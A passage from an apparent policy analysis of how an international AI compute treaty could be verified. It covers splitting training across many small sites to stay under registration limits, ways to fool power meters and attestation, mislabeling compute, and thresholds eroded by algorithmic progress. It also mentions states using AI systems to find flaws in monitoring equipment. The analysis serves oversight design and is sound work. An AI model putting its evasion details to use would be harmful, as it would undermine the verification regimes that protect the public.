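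The proportion penalty reduces a run's effective compute when the model departs from the best balance between the number of weights and the amount of training data for the compute used. Small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the developer trains a model that is too small on too much data. For example, a run across 34 sites performs about 2.7×10^25 operations in two years. An efficiency factor of 0.37 reduces this to 10^25 FLOP, and a proportion penalty of 0.63 then leaves an effective 6.4×10^24 FLOP.

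The table gives the cheapest arrangements that Rahman found. Its first column counts compute after the efficiency losses but before the proportion penalty.

| Compute level reached (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8×10^24 |
| 3.8×10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2×10^25 |
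| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 |

The $1.6 million figure depends more on the registration line than on splitting. A single 16-chip site would reach the 10^24 cap in two years, and adding a second site shortens that by only about five months. Whistleblowers and inspectors have more time to catch a long run, so an evader might prefer a shorter one. Rahman argues that six-month runs would still far exceed the thresholds. This is true of his larger arrangements, but in six months the two sites would reach only about a third of the cap.

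The $31 million run is a more serious threat to a strict cap. Even after accounting for every penalty, it exceeds the MIRI limit sixfold. It needs only 544 chips, and a member of MIRI's team expects monitors to miss far more than that. Splitting the run roughly triples its cost, but a determined company could afford it.

The method becomes extremely wasteful at the top of the table. Going from 101 to 4,706 sites raises the cost more than fortyfold but less than triples effective compute. The largest arrangement uses about 75,000 H100s, which could perform the same 2.1×10^25 FLOP in about eight days in a single data center running at 40 percent of peak speed.

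These upper figures are also extrapolations. Rahman fitted his efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to up to 250 times as many copies. Nobody has published a run larger than Covenant-72B since his paper appeared in May 2026, and the 10^26 run would need about 200 times as much compute. He also assumes that the developer can find tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has yet assembled from the open web. But the techniques keep improving. His model originally assumed 16-fold compression, and he raised the figure to 150 after Covenant-72B did far better than expected. *SPICE* (2026), published in November, introduces a method in which each site exchanges smaller updates with more partners, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows. That loss is the main source of waste in Rahman's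 model, so the large runs would need less compute if the improvement carried over to thousands of sites.

Volunteer projects are less likely to reach that scale. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 but was still about a thousandth of the frontier in late 2025. It doubted that such projects could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. They could violate a strict treaty without catching up, since a run slightly more than twice the size of Covenant-72B would exceed the 10^24 cap.

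A state willing to hide unregistered data centers would do better with a few larger sites than with thousands of tiny ones. Epoch AI reports that splitting training across eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that loss held at larger scale, eight hidden sites with 1,000 H100s each could provide an effective 7×10^25 FLOP a year. That is more than three times what the 4,706 sites would achieve in two years, with about a tenth of the chips. Each site would also be well below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches to succeed.

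### Adding up the parts

Cloud companies could detect some structuring from records they already keep. Seferis and Fist propose that providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body. A job would count as possible training if its total operations, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines passed a set level. The central body would add up each customer's possible training jobs, including jobs that run one after another and parallel jobs that exchange data, and order an inspection if the total was too high. Adding unrelated activity to a job would not lower any of these measurements, so it would not disguise a large run.

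Seferis and Fist write that the scheme would fail if parallel jobs hardly needed to communicate. They considered this unlikely for frontier models because the experiments they knew of involved at most a billion weights and a 500-fold reduction in traffic. They expected communication to remain detectable even after a 1,000-fold reduction. Covenant-72B later reduced traffic more than 4,000-fold with over 70 times as many weights. It was still far smaller than a frontier model, but it went well beyond the experiments on which they had based their judgment.

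The scheme also depends on rival companies, and under a treaty rival countries, sharing information. Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult without this, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among others. Because cloud records do not cover chips that a developer owns, they would help most against companies and non-parties that rent computing power, and very little against a government using its own.

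### Countermeasures

Rahman rated six countermeasures and recommends the first four in this table.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private evaders | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programs | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | medium | medium | low |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |
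| Bandwidth caps | high | low | extreme |
| Internet traffic monitoring | very low | very low | medium |

Bandwidth caps fail because a cap low enough to be useful would slow down millions of households, and anyone who could afford the chips could also pay for a better connection. At 10 Mbps, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million, which would deter most people. At 30 Mbps it would cost only $119 million, and the average American connection already downloads at 310 Mbps and uploads at 57 Mbps.

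Monitoring network traffic would be even less effective. Encryption hides what the sites send, so monitors can see only how much data moves and where it goes. A site in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP can operate with under 40 Mbps, less than a household connection provides. Sites can also exchange data infrequently. INTELLECT-1's sites trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, but accepts that a competent adversary might evade detection.

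A chip registry deals with the accounting problem more directly, because officials can add up everything one owner holds, wherever it is, if the registry includes the small clusters that the MIRI draft exempts. Splitting a run also wastes compute, so the evader needs more chips and leaves more purchases to trace. If chips reported their locations, officials could find the sites, and would have a warning if many chips stopped reporting at once. But one run can combine several types of chip, so old unregistered ones would remain useful to an evader.

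The memory limit would close a gap in how the draft measures clusters. A site with 50 older Nvidia A100 chips counts as slightly less than 16 H100-equivalents, but it has 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, three times as much as 16 H100s, so it can hold a much larger model. Rahman would require registration of any site that exceeds either the existing speed limit or 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for the same quality. Ordinary research workstations would stay exempt. The limit would not affect his cheapest 10^24 run or his 10^26 run, though, because both already use sites with exactly 16 H100s. Barnett suggests lowering the registration threshold for cluster size if a memory limit proves too weak, though this would require a more intrusive search for chips.

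Whistleblower programs work better as the number of sites grows, since every site needs people to buy, install and repair equipment. Rahman cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling, and he would extend them to unauthorized training. Thousands of sites would need a large workforce, but a handful of trusted technicians could probably maintain 34 sites with two servers each. It would also be hard for a foreign reward program to reach people inside a state's own secret project.

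Financial investigators could look for the purchases instead. Private buyers in a market economy would find it hard to conceal $441 million of AI hardware. A $31 million purchase would be harder to trace, and a government could route the spending through its own agencies.

Once investigators have a suspect, a challenge inspection can help with attribution, because evidence at one site may lead to the others. But the inspection might not prove that the site took part in a larger run. Newer training methods let a run continue when some sites drop out, so Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits to the suspected sites. Even for the $31 million run, inspecting all 34 sites would exceed a country's yearly quota of 20 inspections under the MIRI draft.

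## Prohibited work inside declared data centers

Even a regime that had found and registered every chip would still have to determine what the chips were computing, because an H100 can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a model in the afternoon, and it looks the same doing both. Checking what known chips are doing is called workload verification. Under a cap on training, it has to show that nobody ran a forbidden job among a very large number of legal ones.

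A lower cap requires a more thorough check. In a declared facility with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent of the chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in four weeks, so verifiers who accounted for 99 percent of the computing could still miss a violation. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would leave far more room for error.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power and its allocation among the things verifiers can check now or soon. They can find the amount by counting chips. Allocation is harder to check. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, verifiers must confirm both that each declared job was what the operator claims, since a record may be false, and that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did, since a record may be missing.

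### Inspectors, cameras and cables

Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in each declared facility and installing cameras, as Scher and Thiergart propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The main purpose would be to make sure that the chips stay there. This assumes that the host government keeps letting inspectors in and that the servers' contents match their labels. Cameras also don't show what software is running, so a technician starting a prohibited run looks the same as one starting a legal run.

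Inspectors can make prohibited training harder by restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a trained model to answer questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text but not the weight updates of an ordinary training run. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code.

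The suggestion dates from 2024, and training methods that need little communication have improved a great deal since. Rahman estimated that a site can contribute to a run of 10^25 FLOP over less than 40 Mbps. If so, the bandwidth limit would have to be very tight. A group of 128 H100s could also pass 10^24 FLOP on its own in seven or eight months. Slower wiring would therefore do more to enforce a high cap on training compute than a low one.

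### Re-running a sample of the work

Verifiers can also audit how a data center uses its computing. The operator records every job's program, data, chips, hours and results. The verifiers pick some jobs at random, repeat them on hardware they trust and compare the results. They then add up the chip-hours they have confirmed and check whether the remaining chip-hours could contain a violation.

Randomly sampling records is an efficient way to detect false ones. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. The chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number of checks. If one record in ten thousand is false, 3,200 checks have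 only a 27 percent chance, and verifiers need about 30,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

The method assumes that the operator cannot rewrite the records after learning which ones the verifiers will check, and that a repeated job gives the same result. AI chips often produce slightly different numbers from the same program, so the verifiers must allow some tolerance, which an operator may be able to exploit. Recognizing code and data designed to pass a partial re-run is another unsolved problem that Baker and colleagues list. A re-run also cannot reveal a job that the operator left out of the records, so to detect one the verifiers need an independent measure of how much work the chips did.

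### Reading the power supply

Electricity use is an obvious signal to check for prohibited work, because a meter on the power cable does not rely on anything the operator's chips or software report. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier studies from the same year, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, that used labeled examples to teach classifiers to recognize AI training, with 97 and 98 percent accuracy. Detection fell to between 43 and 88 percent when the operator spread a light form of training thinly among other work, although an additional test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate back to at least 98 percent.

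Kimpson took the opposite approach and trained a detector only on permitted work. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran various jobs. The AI jobs used a language model with 168 million weights. The detector was trained on recordings of the chip generating text, processing prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson set its alarm threshold with separate recordings of permitted work, then tested it on five-second windows. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised by any of five methods, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once.

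He also ran the detector continuously for a day in which 188 bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, interrupted the permitted inference. The detector caught every burst, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are excellent results for one chip, but the false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks. The chip was active for only 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours, so the data are consistent with as many as six false alarms an hour during inference. Even the observed rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour in a data center with 100,000 chips, each with its own probe. A practical system would have to pool the signals of many chips, and Kimpson tested a probe on only one.

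An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector raised alarms almost constantly during ordinary scientific-style computing that was new to it. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the permitted recordings, the detector flagged all of the prompt reading too. A cloud company with thousands of customers would therefore have to declare and record a very wide range of work, and inspectors might still have to investigate many harmless alarms.

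The recordings of permitted work are the weakest point, because they have to come from the operator's own chips. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then completely missed one form of hidden training and raised no extra alarms that might have warned the verifiers. Verifiers could expose a badly broken detector by running some known training as a test, but this one still passed. Inspectors would have to control the recording sessions and probably repeat them over several days, because a detector with its threshold set from a short recording on one day flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days.

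Unlike a state, the operator in Kimpson's experiment did not study the detector and adapt to it. Scher and Thiergart assumed an adversary with a state's resources that can run any code to imitate permitted work, and expected power readings to be hard to interpret under those conditions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that earlier classifiers reached 95 percent accuracy with cooperative operators. The 2026 experiments add disguised training, but their conditions are still far from those in a large data center whose government wants the inspectors to fail.

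### How much work a power meter could miss

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden computing of any kind could be consistent with a given power reading. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the total work. But the energy used per operation varies, and the data center's operator controls much of that variation.

On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. An honest operator might have needed the higher amount, so the verifier has to accept an energy total that high. A cheating operator can do the declared work with the lower amount and use the difference for hidden 8-bit operations, which take as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Uncertainty about the chip's background power adds another 41 watts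 of slack.

For example, suppose that declared work uses 42 percent of an A100's peak capacity of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The difference in price frees about 143 joules each second, and the uncertainty about background power frees 41 more. At 0.51 picojoules each, those 184 joules would pay for about 360 trillion hidden operations, or 1.16 times the chip's peak capacity. The general formula is:

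β(h) = the smaller of [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP/F] / r_hidden and (1 − h) × γ

Here β is the hidden work as a multiple of the chip's peak capacity in the declared number format, and h is the share of that capacity used by declared work. The r terms are the energy used per operation, ΔP is the uncertainty in background power, and F is the peak speed. The last term reflects the time left on the chip, where γ is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. In this case γ is 2, so β can exceed 1. The worst case occurs when declared work uses 42 percent of capacity, because a busier chip has less time for hidden work and a less busy one has less declared work to conceal it.

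The figure of 1.16 applies when the cheating operator has every advantage, including hidden operations that multiply zeros and compute nothing useful. In a real matched-energy run, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for a meter combined with a check of the number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The table shows how further checks and assumptions reduce the upper figure. Each row includes the checks and assumptions in the rows above it.

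| Added check or assumption | Upper bound on hidden work, as a multiple of peak capacity |
|---|---|
| Power meter, with the declared number format confirmed | 1.16 |
| Verifiers re-run declared work to measure its energy cost | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a measured language-model computation | 0.071 |
| The chip is never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

Re-running the work helps this much only if the verifiers know the chip's clock speed, which affects the resources each operation uses. No deployable method can yet determine that speed, and unless the verifiers know it, the bound stays near 1 even with re-running. The last two rows are assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip, so better inspection alone would not ensure that they hold.

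For the first row, without any re-running, the same formula gives about 0.4 when it uses the realistic overhead of hidden work. This figure may be more useful to a verifier today, although an operator who varied the clock speed could probably exceed it.

Even the lowest bound, 0.059 of peak capacity, is loose for a strict cap. In a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, that much capacity could perform 10^24 operations in about two days. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s with the chips' own energy counters. They have not worked out a bound for a whole facility, where an operator could also choose how to divide the work among chips.

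### Watching what leaves the building

Network monitoring could make hidden training less useful by keeping its results inside the data center. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every data cable between a data center and the outside world. The device computes hashes of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The device sends only the hashes to the verifiers, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifiers can choose a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a protected facility, which checks it against the declared work.

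The operator could also try to hide messages in the timing or formatting of the traffic, so the device standardizes both. Its design avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, let the operator see everything that goes to the verifiers. Both sides help generate any random numbers the device needs.

The method depends on inspectors to make sure that no other connection exists. It does not directly prevent hidden computing, so an operator could still train a model and keep it inside the data center. Information could also leave hidden in answers to customers, so verifiers would have to recompute some answers and check that they match. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes using this check to reduce the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01 percent, and estimates that such measures might take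 around a year to implement. If the 0.01 percent is a share of traffic, one busy 100-gigabit-per-second link could still leak up to 10 megabits per second. At that rate, a model the size of Covenant-72B could get out in less than two days.

Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Full use would be a larger undertaking, because the operator would have to store all the traffic and someone would have to build the facility that checks it.

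### Reports signed by the chip

Attestation could give verifiers a closer view of the work, because each chip sends them a signed report about its identity and software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes Nvidia's system, in which the company fuses a secret into each chip during manufacture. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key. The verifiers check the report's signature against a chain of five certificates that ends with a root certificate, and ask an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.

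Nvidia already offers attestation as part of confidential computing, which encrypts a cloud customer's data and program so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), verification requires one report from the AI chip and another from the server's main processor, which records the software present at launch. A treaty verifier would instead have to use attestation to learn what the machine's owner did, possibly against the owner's wishes.

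Identifying the software at launch does not alone reveal how much training followed. Baker and colleagues think attested system software could log a chip's activity for confidential analysis, but they list recognizing deliberately disguised programs as an open problem. An H100 already has counters for its operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them weak against an adversary because Nvidia designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware.

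That paper rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least developed. These include secure operation counters and cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model. Leading chip companies might need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and then another 4 years to get enough of them into use. Older chips would remain a problem throughout that period.

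### Who would have to trust whose chips

A signed report is only as reliable as its root of trust, the secret and hardware on which later checks depend. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign a false report that passes every mathematical test. The report could give the wrong location as well as the wrong workload.

Researchers have extracted such secrets from commercial processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that obtained the root secret of an AMD server processor, and describes earlier work that recovered an Intel certification key by physically probing a server's memory. Neither attack was on an Nvidia AI chip, but Nvidia's arrangement also relies on a report from the server's processor, and a forged report could mislead the verifiers about the software. A manufacturer can revoke a key that it knows an attacker has stolen, so a state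 that stole one would have a strong reason to conceal the theft.

Treaty conditions are also harsher than much of the technical research assumes. *PAL*M* (2026) presents a way to attest properties of large AI models, but it assumes that the H100 chip is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks. A state under inspection would own the chips and could examine them in its laboratories for years.

A compromise during design or manufacture would be even harder to repair. Someone might tamper with a part of the design that came from another company, alter the circuits, or substitute a component during packaging, and software updates could not fix any of these changes. The chip would have a genuine key and sign its reports properly, but the reports could be false. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly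 capable adversary.

Trust would depend on where the chips came from and who had them.

| Chips and location | What the United States would have to trust | What China would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| American-designed chips in the United States | its own operators and suppliers | American designers and their keys |
| American-designed chips in China | that China has not extracted keys or altered the chips | that the chips contain no hidden American functions |
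| Chinese-designed chips in China | Chinese designers and their keys | its own operators and suppliers |

Both countries would also have to consider the factories in Taiwan and China that make the chips. China might worry that an American monitoring function could double as a remote off switch, and the United States might worry that a Chinese chip would report whatever Beijing wanted. Open designs would help, but someone would still have to confirm that the finished chips matched them. Baker and colleagues list this check as an unsolved problem.

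*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that treaties should demand chips that make tampering evident, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. It compares this standard with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The standard is more realistic, but the evidence must appear before the operator can finish a prohibited run. Under a strict cap, inspectors who found a broken seal a month later would be too late.

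### A data center that both sides trust

Re-running work and checking network records both require a place to examine sensitive material. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data center, whose hardware and security both sides would check. Operators would send it protected records. It would then repeat the relevant computations and report whether they complied, without showing the models or data to the other side. Simple, narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in the ordinary data centers would supply the evidence.

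With a shared facility, states would no longer have to establish that every AI chip in every declared facility was trustworthy, but they would still have to agree on the chips, software and guards in the shared one. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order." A hidden flaw could let one side falsify the results or steal the other's secrets, which gives both sides reasons to hesitate.

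Harack and colleagues base their proposal on deliberately pessimistic assumptions that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that the rules may have to cover military and intelligence work. They allow for these difficulties in their estimate that data-center rules could become verifiable after five years of work. But the estimate is for a system that nobody has built, and that may come too late for a treaty that has to start sooner.

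Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification so that a failure in one need not defeat the whole regime: security features in AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, any one layer could verify compliance if states implemented it fully. The layers that rely on people could begin with little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect adversaries to be able to circumvent the technical layers until research on them progresses substantially.

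The technical layers may also be less independent than they appear. Network taps and analog sensors would both rely on trusted computers to analyze or repeat the work, so one compromised facility could undermine both. The scheme also covers only violations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Five thousand H100s could perform about 1.6×10^25 operations in three months, or 16 times the MIRI draft's cap. A system that reliably caught violations of that size would support a looser agreement, but not necessarily the MIRI draft.

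Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that detecting prohibited work within days could be too slow if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. It also warns that a cheating state might use millions of expert-level AI systems to search the monitoring equipment for vulnerabilities. Five years of work on verification would therefore have to produce methods that can withstand much stronger attackers than today's.

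### Accurate records with the wrong labels

Even perfect records of what the chips did may not show whether the work was allowed. Developers often improve a model by having it attempt many problems, grading the answers and training on the results. Producing the answers is inference, and a power meter or signed report could correctly identify it, but its purpose depends on what happens to the answers afterward. Misclassification is labeling real work in a way that understates its contribution to prohibited development.

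A proposal to audit AI companies shows how difficult it can be to classify their computing jobs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies slow AI development by moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable. Each company would log its jobs, including the user, chip type, time and data, and record whether inference outputs are used in training. People and AI classifiers would then separate capabilities work from everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

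In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially devotes 64 percent of its computing power to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers, and leaves 7 percent idle. The rest goes to safeguards, other research and customer work that feeds back into training. In the copy of the proposal on the blog of their organization, the AI Futures Project, capabilities research falls to 19 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent. The company would then have a strong incentive to relabel some of its research.

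Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that a company could defeat such an audit by misdescribing the computing that auditors can see or by using computing that they cannot see. Dean and Larsen add that both can happen without deliberate deception. A team under pressure to meet a limit may describe a borderline project generously or get useful work done on another company's machines. Dean and Larsen's definition counts any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that many cases will be hard to judge.

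Publishing descriptions of, for example, 30 randomly selected projects from outside the capabilities category would provide some protection. If auditors picked projects in proportion to their computing use, and 6 percent of the computing outside that category was mislabeled, the sample would have an 84 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. The auditors would still have to recognize it from its description.

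Dean and Larsen judge their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown under adversarial pressure. They estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail, so the figure is best read as a design target.

An error of 6 percent may be acceptable when the aim is to cut capabilities research by more than two-thirds, but it is much too large for a strict cap on individual training runs. If OpenAI's auditors had misclassified 6 percent of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, they would have misclassified about 100,000. In a single run at the usual 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and, in about five months, match the compute used to train Grok 4.

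The audits would also be harder to apply to governments than to companies. An outside auditor can ask a company's staff why they ran an experiment, and the company can face legal penalties for lying. In a secret state project, the people assigning the labels and the officials who could punish them would work for the same government. A rival would need its own access to the plans and code behind the labels, which governments may consider more sensitive than the number of chips they own.

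## Computing limits that stop limiting capability

A party can keep to a compute threshold exactly, without hiding chips or mislabeling jobs, and still build the kind of system the negotiators wanted to prevent, because the threshold no longer matches the danger. Better inspection would not solve this problem, which Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, treats as different from hidden clusters and split training runs.

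A limit on training compute makes sense if dangerous capabilities require a lot of computing, the amount they require stays about the same, and developers spend it on training, the stage the regime measures. More computing still improves performance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but that may not always be true. Scher and colleagues point out that current AI systems need far more data than a human does to learn, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. They also concede that their draft would not be robust if an approach other than deep learning succeeded with far less hardware.

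The amount of computing needed for a given capability is already falling, and quickly.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which reach the same capability with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at the cap C matches a run of C × g^t at signing. With a threefold improvement each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after three years would match one of 2.7×10^25 FLOP at signing. That is slightly more computing than GPT-4 took, and the model would be considerably better than GPT-4, because the methods in use at signing would already be better than those OpenAI used for it. If restrictions on research cut the improvement to 1.5 times a year, the run after three years would match one of only about 3.4×10^24 FLOP at signing.

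The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study of 231 models. It found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction per year.

Newer estimates are mostly higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable." MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted separate trends at several levels of a benchmark index. The median trend was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average gave the 60-fold in the title. It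 forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 FLOP run matches after one year (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) | Time to match a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.5×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 3×10^24 | 2.7×10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^27 | 2.7 years |
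| 20-fold | 2×10^25 | 8×10^27 | 2.1 years |

The higher rates probably should not be projected over three years of a treaty. They describe catching up, in which a developer needs less computing to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Followers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. If a treaty froze the frontier, they could still catch up with the best models that existed at signing, perhaps within a year or two, but then they would have nobody to follow. Further progress would depend on new discoveries, for which the older threefold estimate seems a more sensible starting point.

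An average rate can also mislead, because the gains come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models use today. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A threshold reviewed every year could be badly out of date within months of such a discovery.

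According to the same study, the gains from new methods over a decade may have been only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. New methods seem to help large runs most, so a cap might reduce their benefit. But 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than the MIRI draft's cap, so this is weak evidence about runs near 10^24.

### Gains outside the training run

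A model can also improve without new training. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and an operator can have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Both methods use more computing on each question and leave the weights unchanged. Daley argues that the extra computing can add new capabilities.

The MIRI draft does little to limit the computation used for inference. It restricts research into better inference methods, but its rules on training techniques do not cover methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as prompting, so running an existing model for longer is legal. The owner of a declared data center with 100,000 H100s may perform 10^24 operations of inference every seven hours.

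Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Better algorithms alone account for a fall of about 3-fold a year. At the 5-fold rate, a fixed budget would buy 125 times as much use after three years. A treaty might slow this, since part of the fall comes from competition and better hardware.

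It is harder to say how much capability the extra inference adds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. But those models also had additional training in how to reason, so the extra inference cannot explain all of the acceleration.

Further training of existing models is a more familiar route, and the MIRI draft caps it at 10^23 FLOP. The original training of a model like DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24, but post-training has usually needed much less computing than the main run, so even this small allowance may be useful. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report, and the draft's article on training has no rule for adding up successive runs on one model. A developer could apparently carry out ten runs of just under 10^22, one after another, without reporting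 any of them. Negotiators could close this gap on paper with a cumulative limit for each model, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it on clusters too small to require registration.

A developer can also train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The new model then benefits from computation already done. The draft defines a training run as computation that optimizes a model's weights, so on a plain reading, generating the answers does not count toward the cap. Because the draft's approval rules cover methods of generating data, inspectors could refuse to approve distillation in runs above 10^22 FLOP, but nobody would check smaller runs.

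Developers who start from released weights can skip the expensive stage of training, as could anyone who stole a model's weights. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone can download them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that users can remove a released model's safeguards through further training at little cost. Licenses are weak protection. Users allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the license forbade it.

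The date of signing therefore matters a great deal. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Open models released before a treaty begins will stay available, and people can apply any later method for getting more out of a model to them. Scher and colleagues accept that limits on training will not be enough if someone has already trained a system that is dangerous when used. Governments would then have to control inference too, which would be much more invasive.

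### Restricting research

The MIRI draft's main remedy is to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research. Limits on chips alone would not do this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing the experiments in each innovation's original paper used. Nine needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36.

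A member of MIRI's team compared the same data with the draft's limits. About two-thirds of the innovations came from experiments that used less computing capacity than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP. The chip controls would therefore have blocked only around a third of this research, even if everyone had obeyed them.

These figures probably understate how much computing the research used. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing of ideas at scale. He also had no data on the closed laboratories and did not study post-training. But researchers who were short of chips would waste less computing, so the research may have needed less than it used.

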